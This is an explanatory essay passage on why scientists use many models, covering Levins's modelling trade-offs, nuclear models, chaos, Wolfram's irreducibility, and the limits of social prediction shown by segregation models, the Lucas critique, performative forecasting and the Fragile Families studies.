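Philosophers on both sides of this dispute agree that psychologists today should work in psychological terms. Fodor thought that psychology will always need its own categories. Kim thought that its laws hold only because of underlying physical states, but he denied that this makes psychology a pseudo-science, and he expected research on each species to keep using psychological terms. Sober argued that if psychologists have good evidence for a hypothesis, advances in physics give them no reason to drop it.

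Lugg added that even a convinced reductionist may want most of the effort to go into the higher-level sciences, because a reduction needs "something reasonably well worked out to reduce". Memory research supports his point. Psychologists had to distinguish short-term from long-term memory by testing people and animals before anyone could look for the molecules that turn one into the other. Shiu and his colleagues likewise knew which neurons to check in their simulation because they knew from watching flies what feeding and grooming look like.

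## Why do scientists use many separate models for one complex system?

Even researchers who work at a single level, without trying to derive it from a lower one, rarely agree on one model. Climate scientists run several different simulations of the same climate, economists draw on a stock of models when they advise governments, and nuclear physicists use models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) calls this coexistence ubiquitous. Some of the reasons for it concern the people who build the models and might not apply to a machine.

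### Models for different purposes

In the 1960s population biologists were trying to combine genetics, which usually treated the environment as constant, with ecology, which ignored evolution. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, called it "naive" to attempt this with a single model that included everything. He estimated that such a model would need about 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and Levins thought that even if they could, the solution would be so complicated that it "would have no meaning for us".

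Biologists have to simplify. Levins argued that they want models that are general, realistic and precise, but have to sacrifice one of these qualities to get more of the other two.

- Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure the few quantities that affect one population in the short term and get precise predictions for that population only.
- Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. A typical choice is Vito Volterra's equations for x prey and y predators, dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = cxy − dy. These apply to any predator and prey and have exact consequences, but they leave out time lags and crowding, so without predators the prey would multiply for ever.
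- Levins himself preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or bends one way or the other, and predicted, for example, that tropical species would differ from temperate ones in a certain direction, without saying by how much.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that there is no necessary trade-off between generality, realism and precision. They define a model as more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect, and precise if it predicts definite numbers (quoted in Plutynski 2006). So adding a variable can sometimes improve a model in one respect without making it worse in the others. For instance, adding a limit on population size to a model of unlimited growth makes it more realistic and lets it cover more populations, and it still predicts definite numbers.

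Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied this. Almost any change improves a poor model, but as the model gets better, biologists can eventually improve it in one respect only by making it worse in another. He asked why anyone would stop adding terms if extra terms always helped. He also thought that counting variables was a bad measure of realism. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is simple but reasonable. One that lists only zinc and magnesium has more variables but is less realistic, because it implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter.

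In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, Jay Odenbaugh defended Levins by treating the trade-off as a practical one, caused by the complexity of the systems and the limits of the researchers. *A strategy to what end?* (Hasnes-Beninson, 2024) reads Levins similarly, as saying that a model that maximised all three qualities would be unmanageable. This reading makes Levins's claim easier to defend, but it also makes the trade-off depend on who is building the model. A machine that could handle more equations could build a model with more of all three qualities, provided someone had measured the quantities in those equations.

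Since every simplified model contains false assumptions, biologists also need to know whether a result depends on them. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the results they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. His main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. To see why this might be true, suppose a specialist plant leaves 2 offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1 in either. In a field with equal numbers of wet and dry patches, specialists average 1.1 offspring and outcompete the generalists. If the whole field is wet one year and dry the next, the number of specialists is multiplied by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 every two years, so the generalists outcompete them.

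Levins reached the same conclusion from three models: one of two habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one of a single gene with two variants. He needed the third because the first two ignored genetics and looked only for the best possible population, so they could have shared a mistake.

### Models that contradict each other

Models with different purposes can often be combined or used side by side, like a road map and a geological map of the same area. The philosopher Margaret Morrison described a harder case, in which scientists explain one object with models that make conflicting assumptions about it. Her best-known example is the atomic nucleus.

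The *liquid-drop model* treats the protons and neutrons in a nucleus like the molecules in a drop of liquid. For a nucleus with A particles, of which Z are protons, the energy needed to pull it completely apart is roughly

B = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z²/A^(1/3) − a₄(A − 2Z)²/A.

In order, the terms represent the attraction between neighbouring particles, the missing neighbours of particles at the surface, the electrical repulsion between protons, and a penalty for having unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. Physicists fit the four constants to measurements. The formula explains why splitting uranium releases energy. If a nucleus with 236 particles and 92 protons splits into equal halves, creating the extra surface takes up about 180 million electronvolts (MeV), but separating the protons releases about 360 MeV, and the other two terms don't change. The predicted net release of 180 MeV is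 close to the measured value of around 200 MeV.

However, nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons, and the liquid-drop model doesn't explain these "magic numbers". It can't explain the spin or magnetism of nuclei either (FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, *Shell model*). Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen explained the magic numbers with the *shell model*, in which each particle moves in its own orbit through the average field of all the others, much like an electron in a Hartree–Fock calculation. A nucleus with a magic number of protons or neutrons has full shells of them, as a noble gas atom has full shells of electrons.

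In the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, particles constantly jostle their neighbours, but in the shell model they travel almost freely across the nucleus. *Models of the Nucleus* describes how physicists use the drop model to explain fission and scattering, and the shell model to explain nuclear decay and the excitation of single particles. It argues that the models are incompatible as descriptions of things but compatible as descriptions of processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morrison emphasised how hard it is to defend the value of inconsistent models without treating them as mere instruments. If both models succeed, the success of either is poor evidence that a nucleus is as that model describes it.

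Physicists have since removed some of the conflict. Two protons can't occupy the same state, and neither can two neutrons, so a collision can happen only if there are empty states for the particles to move into. In an undisturbed nucleus nearly all the low-energy states are full, so the particles move freely even though the forces between them are strong. In 1967 Vilen Strutinsky combined the models by calculating the energy of a drop and then adding a correction for the shells. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Theoretical Models* describes another extension, Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson's *collective model*, which adds rotations and vibrations of the whole nucleus to the shell model. A contradiction between models may therefore mean that scientists don't yet know why each one works, and they may be able to find out.

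### Different variables at different scales

A geneticist who wants to know whether a gene will spread doesn't need to follow every chemical reaction in every animal. The calculation summarises the effects of all that physiology in one number for each genetic type, its *fitness*, which measures how many offspring that type leaves. Levins called such summary quantities *sufficient parameters*. Renormalisation explains why a few of them are enough near a critical point, but biologists usually have to find them by trial and error.

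A summary also loses information. In Levins's example, an environment may be uncertain because the weather varies or because the habitat is patchy, and a model that includes only the total uncertainty can't distinguish the two. Someone who wanted to protect a species would need to know which, and so would need a second, more detailed model as well.

In *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, the philosopher Mitchell (2023) gives the example of a protein folding into its working shape. Physicists model the energies of the different shapes and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Some parts of the protein attract water and others repel it, so chemists represent the water more realistically, but they leave out the other molecules in the cell. Biologists include those molecules, some of which help proteins to fold.

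Differences in speed are as much of an obstacle as differences in size. A simulation that follows individual atoms has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds to capture their vibrations. Simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second therefore takes 500 billion steps, and an hour in the life of a cell would take almost two billion billion. Biologists who study cells average over the vibrations and treat anything much slower than the cell as fixed.

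Modelling two processes separately can go wrong if their speeds don't differ much. Ecologists could ignore evolution as long as populations rose and fell much faster than their genes changed. Levins wrote his paper partly because of growing evidence that the two happen at similar speeds, so neither the ecologists' model nor the geneticists' could safely treat the other's variables as constant.

### Chaos limits how far ahead a model can predict

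Extra detail often improves a model's predictions surprisingly little, so scientists might have reason to keep these simplified models even if a computer were fast enough to run the most detailed one.

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run, using numbers rounded to three decimal places. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four days of simulated time, and within two months the runs no longer resembled each other. Systems in which tiny differences grow exponentially are called *chaotic*. Their laws may be deterministic, meaning that the present state fixes the future, but nobody can measure that state exactly.

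Suppose errors double every period T. An initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/T) after a time t, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. This happens at

t = T log₂(E/e).

Measuring ten times more accurately replaces e with e/10 and lengthens the forecast by T log₂ 10, or about 3.3 periods. If E is a thousand times e, the forecast lasts about 10 periods. With instruments ten times more accurate it lasts 13.3, and with instruments a thousand times more accurate it lasts 20. In Lorenz's simulation, a tenfold improvement would have added 13 days. In the real atmosphere it may add less, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double much faster than errors in large ones.

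The limit applies to the exact state of the system, but not to some averages. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the seasons depend on the tilt of the Earth and hardly at all on today's winds. Climate scientists want to know about averages over decades, so they need to model slow influences, such as the oceans and greenhouse gases, that barely affect next week's weather. This is one reason they don't simply run a weather forecast for longer.

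### Wolfram's claim that some systems have no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, described a limit on prediction that would remain even if the starting state were known perfectly. An astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet orbiting a star will be in a million years, without working through the years in between. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps requires carrying out all of them. He suggested that such processes are common in nature and are the underlying reason complex systems are hard to understand. A computer might still forecast an irreducible process by performing the steps faster than nature does.

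Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that people seldom want to know every detail. They studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, discarded some of the differences between blocks, and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks correctly from any starting row. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

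Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether all three cells were 1. Every three steps, these records change according to the much simpler rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Anyone can therefore work out without a simulation that a run of ten all-1 blocks loses one block from each end every three steps and disappears after fifteen steps.

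Finding coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules is less reassuring than it sounds. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and they acknowledge that the predictable description they found for it is trivial, since it captures only the fact that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first row. They also constructed an irreducible automaton with a more useful coarse description, but they did so by running two unrelated automata side by side and ignoring the complicated one. For the other 16 rules they found no coarse description, and they didn't know whether a larger search would have found any.

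In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) draws the bolder conclusion from this work that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. He points out that air molecules move chaotically but still obey the ideal gas law. His conclusion may be true of gases, but the gas law only helps us work out pressure or temperature, not where one molecule will be. People often ask about individual outcomes in human affairs, such as who will win an election or whether a particular bank will fail, and there may be no predictable average that answers these questions.

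### When several models beat one

Several rough models can make better forecasts together than most of them make alone. The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that shows why. If the forecasts are s₁, s₂ and so on, their average is s̄ and the true value is θ, then

(s̄ − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − s̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, which measures how much they disagree. To see why, note that each forecast's error equals (sᵢ − s̄) + (s̄ − θ), where sᵢ is the forecast, s̄ is the average forecast and θ is the true value. Squaring this sum and averaging over all the forecasts gives the result, because the differences from the average add up to zero and so the cross term vanishes.

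Suppose two models forecast 10 and 20 and the true value is 18. Their squared errors are 64 and 4, with an average of 34. Both forecasts are 5 away from their average of 15, so their variance is 25. The squared error of the average forecast is (15 − 18)² = 9, which equals the average squared error minus the variance, 34 − 25.

The average can never do worse than a model picked at random, but it can do worse than the best one. In this example, the forecast of 20 had a squared error of only 4. Averaging is most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best. It helps very little if the models make the same mistake. Forecasts of 10 and 12, for example, have an average squared error of 50 and a variance of 1, so the squared error of their average is still 49.

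Disagreement between models is not valuable in itself. Adding a third forecast of 60 to the original two raises the variance, but it moves the average to 30 and the squared error to 144. The models need to be reasonably accurate and wrong in different ways, which usually means that they rest on different assumptions or data. Levins's method of trusting what several models agree on requires the same condition, because models that share an error may agree on a wrong result.

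### Is the plurality permanent?

Some philosophers think science will always need many models because the world itself is disunified. Nancy Cartwright describes a "dappled world", in which laws hold in some places, such as well-controlled laboratories, but not necessarily everywhere. In an example she takes from the logical empiricist Neurath, the wind carries off a banknote in a Vienna square, and no physicist can predict where it will land. Most physicists would say that the note obeys Newton's laws and that the air is too complicated to calculate, but Cartwright thinks they take this on faith. In *The Metaphysics of the Disunified World* (1994), she adds that people can believe in a single real world and still be pluralists, and that a theory is one tool among many for making a model.

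The physicists' explanation seems better, though Cartwright is right that nobody has checked Newton's laws on the banknote. Engineers can already calculate simpler flows of air around solid objects, and their calculations become less accurate in the way one would expect as the flow gets more turbulent.

Mitchell accepts that everything consists of physical things, and her argument doesn't require any gaps in the laws of physics. But she warns against confusing physicalism with "physics-ism", the idea that every good description must reduce to one in physics. All models, including those in physics, leave things out, and one partial description may not be translatable into another. A model that left nothing out would be more like a duplicate of the system, and studying it would help scientists little more than studying the original. She expects "islands of local unification" but no final theory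 that replaces all the other models.

As with the simulated microprocessor, this argument is convincing about explanation but less so about prediction. Someone who could run a copy of an economy faster than the original could test a policy on it without understanding the result.

Other philosophers think at least some of these models are needed only temporarily. Rival models may coexist only until the evidence favours one of them. Models of separate features may later be combined, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of astrophysicists studying a radio source. Levins attributed the number of models partly to "a mind that can only cope with few variables at a time", and he insisted that the conflict between approaches "is about method, not nature".

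Limits on computing and measurement probably explain more of why scientists use many models than Cartwright allows. Better computers have already let chemists replace some rules of thumb with calculations, and physicists may eventually do the same for the nucleus. But faster computers can't make up for missing measurements, and in chaotic systems the precision those measurements need grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. Anyone with finite instruments will therefore need separate models for some purposes, even if the world is completely physical and its laws have no exceptions.

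### Would many models inside one machine count as one?

An AI system that plans needs a *world model*, a representation of how the world responds to its actions. A single system could contain thousands of models of different things, and whether to call them one model or many is partly a choice of words. Levins held that a satisfactory theory is usually "a cluster of models", and on that view a well-organised cluster would count as one theory.

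The difficult part of combining models is organising them. A program that contained both the liquid-drop and the shell model would only be a collection unless it could decide which to use for a given question and what to do when they disagreed. Some neural networks learn a version of this. In a *mixture of experts*, one part of the network sends each input to a few of many specialised parts, and training adjusts all of them together. Engineers reasonably call the whole network one model, but it can still contain inconsistent accounts of the same subject, because training rewards good outputs and doesn't directly require the parts to agree.

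Human specialists usually know only a few models well and rely on colleagues for the rest, so a machine that could compare thousands of models would have an advantage. But the rule for choosing between models is also a claim about the world and needs its own evidence. If one model predicts that a rumour will cause a bank run and another predicts that depositors will ignore it, the machine can choose between them only if it has learned from how depositors responded to earlier rumours about banks, and only if depositors still behave the same way.

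## Why are societies harder to model than molecules?

All electrons are identical, and publishing research about them doesn't change how they behave. People differ from each other, copy each other, have new ideas, and read forecasts about themselves. Each of these makes it harder to predict a society from facts about its members, and faster computers would not remove the difficulty. When social scientists have tested their predictions of grades, births, lifespans and hit songs, the predictions have mostly been poor.

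### Small differences that decide what a crowd does

Physicists can ignore most facts about the individual molecules in a gas because the differences between them average out. Differences between people sometimes don't.

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid to represent residents from two groups, and left some squares empty.

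1. Each resident looks at the people on the neighbouring squares, of whom there are at most eight.
2. Residents are content if at least a certain share of these neighbours, say a third, belong to their own group.
3. Anyone who is not content moves to an empty square where they would be.
4. This continues until nobody wants to move.

In a model town with two groups, nobody objects to a mixed neighbourhood or to being in the minority, yet the groups usually end up living largely apart. In a popular computer version, residents who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them typically end up with about 70%. Each move changes the mix in both the neighbourhood a resident leaves and the one they join, which can push others below their limit and make them move too. People would probably not predict this separation from the residents' preferences alone, and would think the residents much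 less tolerant than they are if they saw only the final map. The model doesn't prove that real cities became segregated in this way, since landlords, lenders and differences in income also played a part.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a more extreme case in 1978. A crowd of 100 people stands in a square, and each person will join a riot once enough others have. One person needs nobody else to start, one needs 1 other rioter, one needs 2, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. But if someone who needs 2 other rioters replaces the person who needs 1, the first person riots alone. A survey would hardly distinguish the two crowds, because the average number of rioters that people need is 49.50 in one and 49.51 in the other.

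Granovetter chose these numbers to make his point, and a crowd with several people at each low threshold would be much less fragile. But his example shows that one detail about one person in a crowd can matter more than everything else, and a forecaster may not know which detail it is. The opposite happens near a critical point in physics, where renormalisation shows that most details of the atoms stop mattering.

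### Ordinary buyers, strange markets

Economists have shown precisely how little they can derive from general facts about individuals. A person's *excess demand* for a good is the amount they want at current prices minus the amount they already own. A market is in equilibrium when the total excess demand for every good is zero. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out what forms total excess demand can take if everyone is a textbook consumer who has consistent preferences and spends their whole budget.

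Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, explain that total excess demand has to satisfy only three conditions. It has no jumps as prices change, it stays the same if all prices double, and it obeys *Walras' law*, which means that the total value of what people want equals the total value of what they own, whatever the prices. As long as no price gets too close to zero, any function that meets these conditions is the total excess demand of some group of textbook consumers, and the group needs only as many people as there are goods. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) adds that the result doesn't extend in the obvious way to all positive prices, but economists seldom care about goods that are almost free.

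Toda and Walsh show how simple an economy can be and still misbehave. In a version of their example, Ann and Ben each own ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine. Each gets x − x²/30 units of satisfaction from x units of either good, but Ann gives bread a weight of 0.1 and wine a weight of 0.9, while Ben does the opposite. Let p be the price of a bottle, measured in loaves. Setting the total demand for bread equal to the twenty loaves that exist gives, after some algebra,

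(p − 1)(0.18p² − 0.64p + 0.18) = 0.

This has three solutions, at prices of about 0.31, 1 and 3.25. Ann may therefore give Ben four loaves for four bottles, 4.8 loaves for 1.5 bottles, or 1.5 loaves for 4.8 bottles. Their tastes and possessions are the same in all three cases. If their satisfaction grew with the logarithm of x instead, the only equilibrium price would be 1.

This happens because a price change has two effects. A higher price makes wine a worse buy, but it also makes people with wine to sell richer, and they may spend some of that wealth on wine. If the second effect is strong enough, demand for wine can rise with its price.

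According to *Second-Order, Dissipative Tâtonnement* (2011), the theorem implies that the behaviour of individuals places almost no constraints on the form of the whole economy. This is true if the theorist can choose everyone's tastes and possessions freely, but real people have particular ones. Toda and Walsh list many conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. One is that everyone has the same tastes and would divide their spending between goods in the same way however rich they were. Another is that everyone owns goods in the same proportions and isn't too averse to risk. An economist can't assume that a real population meets such conditions, so they have to collect data on how tastes and wealth vary across it. A chemist doesn't need to collect such data on water molecules, because they all have the same charges and masses.

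### The Lucas critique

Even a model that fits past data very well can fail when a government uses it to choose a policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, when governments relied on large models with equations fitted to people's behaviour under earlier policies. That behaviour depends partly on people's expectations, which depend partly on policy, so a new policy can change the relationships the equations describe.

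Suppose that the unemployment rate, in per cent, really follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Employers hire more when prices rise faster than people expected. For years the central bank has kept inflation around 2%, with random ups and downs, and people have come to expect 2%. A statistician studying this period finds that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A minister then concludes that 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 3%, and at first it does. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation stays at 6%.

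The statistician could not have learned from the data that expected inflation mattered, because it hadn't varied. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned about this problem in the late 1960s, before many countries experienced high inflation and high unemployment together.

Lucas recommended building models from things that a change of policy does not alter, such as people's tastes and the available technology. But, as noted above, knowing that people have consistent tastes implies very little about a whole economy. Many of the models that followed avoided this problem by treating all households as one "representative" household. A real population's demand need not be as well behaved as that household's.

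The critique matters most for large or unfamiliar changes. A central bank raising interest rates by a quarter of a point can still learn a lot from the many times it has done so before.

### Popper on ideas nobody has had yet

Karl Popper thought he could show that some predictions about society are logically impossible. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows.

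1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is hard to refute, though it sounds implausible. If a physicist in 1900 had predicted the theory of the transistor in full, the discovery would have happened in 1900. Popper claimed that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

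His argument covers the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. For decades, chip makers planned around Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, before anyone knew which inventions would make this possible. The argument also applies only to what a predictor itself will learn. Someone who knows more can foresee what someone else will discover, as a teacher often does with a pupil. Many social forecasts, such as the number of schoolchildren next year, hardly depend on new ideas.

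Popper's conclusion is therefore too broad, but it is still true that nobody can predict in detail events that depend on ideas nobody has had yet. These include some of the most important events in history. For example, nobody in 1930 could have foreseen how the war with Japan would end in 1945, because nuclear fission wasn't discovered until 1938.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Social scientists call this *reflexivity*. A forecast can help to bring about what it predicts, as when a warning that a bank may fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, or help to prevent it, as when drivers crowd onto a road that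 an app has described as clear.

Consider a candidate whose supporters are less likely to vote if they think the election is already won. If a pollster announces that the candidate will get a share p of the vote, the actual share is

0.65 − 0.3p.

| Announced share | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 65% | 45.5% |
| 45.5% | 51.4% |
| 51.4% | 49.6% |
| 50% | 50% |

Voters react to the forecast, but a pollster can still be exactly right by announcing 50%. Announcing 65% will produce an error of almost twenty points.

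In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that there is always a forecast that comes true after being announced if the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Let R(p) be the result, between 0 and 1, of announcing the forecast p. At p = 0 the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher. So R(p) − p starts at or above zero and ends at or below it. Because R(p) − p is continuous, it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast comes true.

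A pollster who knows that a self-consistent forecast exists still has to find it. In the table, the pollster does this by announcing each result as the next forecast, and every round reduces the error to 0.3 times its previous size. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by more than one point near the equilibrium, the errors would grow instead. Real pollsters also can't repeat the same election until their forecast matches the result.

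The reaction may not be continuous either. If the candidate gets 60% of the vote when the announced forecast is 50% or lower, and 40% when it is any higher, no announced forecast can come true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think social reactions are so often discontinuous that the 1954 result rarely applies. The 1954 result still had a large influence on economics. John Muth built on it in 1961 when he proposed that people's expectations match the predictions of the relevant theory.

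Computer scientists took up the problem in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. In the original framework, by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues, a company fits a model to data, uses it, collects new data that the model has influenced, and fits the model again. The process settles down if people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to the model, for much the same reason that the pollster's errors shrink. The final model is *stable*, meaning that it is the best one for the data its own use produces, but a different model might have produced data that it could predict even better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that one can predict people well either by learning how they behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

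*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters don't need continuity if they choose their announcements partly at random. In the example without a solution, a pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50% or slightly more. The average forecast and the average result would both be about 50%, though each forecast would be ten points off.

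He also shows that a public forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast by letting the true probability become αp̂ + (1 − α)p, where p̂ is the forecast, p is what the probability would otherwise have been, and α measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. In the extreme case of α = 1, if an agency announces that each of 100 banks has a 50% chance of collapsing, about half of them will collapse, and the forecast will look honest and accurate. But it won't have helped anyone tell which banks would collapse, and a forecast of 0% would also have come true.

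To allow for reflexivity, a social scientist needs a separate theory of who will hear a forecast, whether they will believe it, and what they will do about it. In physics, by contrast, quantum mechanics itself describes how a measurement disturbs an electron, and the disturbance doesn't depend on what the physicist predicts. Some writers nevertheless think the problem isn't peculiar to social science. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) quotes Friedman's Nobel lecture, which groups self-fulfilling prophecies with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and Gödel's theorem in mathematics as limits on separating the observer from the observed.

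### How predictable is one person's life?

Reflexivity disappears if nobody hears the forecast. The Fragile Families Challenge avoided this difficulty because researchers were trying to predict events that had already happened.

The Challenge used a long-running study of thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Interviewers questioned the parents when the children were born and again at ages one, three, five and nine, and later also questioned the children and their teachers. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used these data to model six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken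 part in job training. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables for each of about 4,000 families. They saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes they had held back.

The organisers scored the models by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect model scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. As Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview, the best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%. The best models were also only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables that an expert had picked. (Scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare, because some of these events were much rarer than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)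 as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying* predictive accuracy gives the rates as 6% for eviction and 21% for losing a job.)

The teams used many methods but made similar mistakes, so combining their predictions could not have helped much. Sara McLanahan, who founded the underlying study, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables.

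In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 families, mostly choosing children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. They divided the model's error into two parts. *Learning error* comes from failing to find the true average outcome for children with the same recorded data. *Irreducible error* comes from differences in outcome among those children, which no model can predict from that data.

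They found several sources of irreducible error. Some errors came from events after the last interview, at age nine. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and she eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75, because he took his online classes that term in the basement, where he played video games. In other cases the survey missed something that had already happened. One girl did better than predicted partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning. Another had a violent relationship with her mother, which the survey recorded only as "not very close".

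These stories are plausible, but people can usually find a reason for what happened to them, and nobody knows whether the same events would have affected other children the same way. The interviewers didn't find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Asking many more questions increases learning error because there are more possible combinations of answers. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, so almost every child is unlike all the others.

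The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, 2026). The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The median improvement over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes were those that change slowly or follow a regular course, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

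The sample was small, at 2,121 families, so more data might help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in the Netherlands. In a competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. They had a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and some researchers also had government records covering about six million people.

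The best model based on the records found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked out had one. The best survey model found 66%, and 91% of its picks were right. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made the task easier, but the models based on records did no better after the researchers adjusted for this. Adding records for more than about 100,000 people hardly helped. The survey had an advantage because it asked people whether they intended to have children, and a model that used only this question did better than most of the entries.

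Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which everyone's intentions were known and never changed, so the only uncertainty came from luck in conceiving, miscarriages and failed contraception. They used the F1 score, which combines the two percentages above and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The best possible survey model would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94, while the real one scored 0.76. So chance in reproduction explains some of the error, and the rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods, and other kinds of chance that the simulation left out.

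Broad measures of how someone is doing are easier to predict than single events. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) mentions a study that predicted people's social and economic status in midlife from 4,000 variables with an R² of 0.5. Intelligence, education and family background have lasting effects.

### One set of songs, eight different charts

Survey researchers see each life only once, so they can't check whether it would go the same way again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same history several times in the Music Lab experiment, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

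Researchers set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", and visitors saw only the downloads from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

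Downloads by people who couldn't see other people's choices provided a measure of each song's quality. In the eight worlds, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones than among people who chose independently. In a second version of the experiment, the website ranked the songs by popularity, which made other people's choices more noticeable. The differences between songs grew, and so did the differences between worlds.

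The researchers concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove this unpredictability. That is true of knowledge about the participants as a group, since the groups were statistically alike. But each world contained different people arriving in a different order, and these details may have determined every result. As in Granovetter's crowd, a forecaster would have needed to know who came first and what they liked.

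In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, the researchers swapped the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. The false popularity became real for most songs. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so quality still limited how far a false belief could spread.

### What remains predictable

Data that predict group averages very well can be nearly useless for predicting individuals. Breen and Seltzer studied about 121,000 American men born in 1910. College graduates lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling, a large and reliable difference. Yet the best model, which used education, income, race, occupation and other facts recorded at around age 30, had an R² of only 0.013 for each man's age at death.

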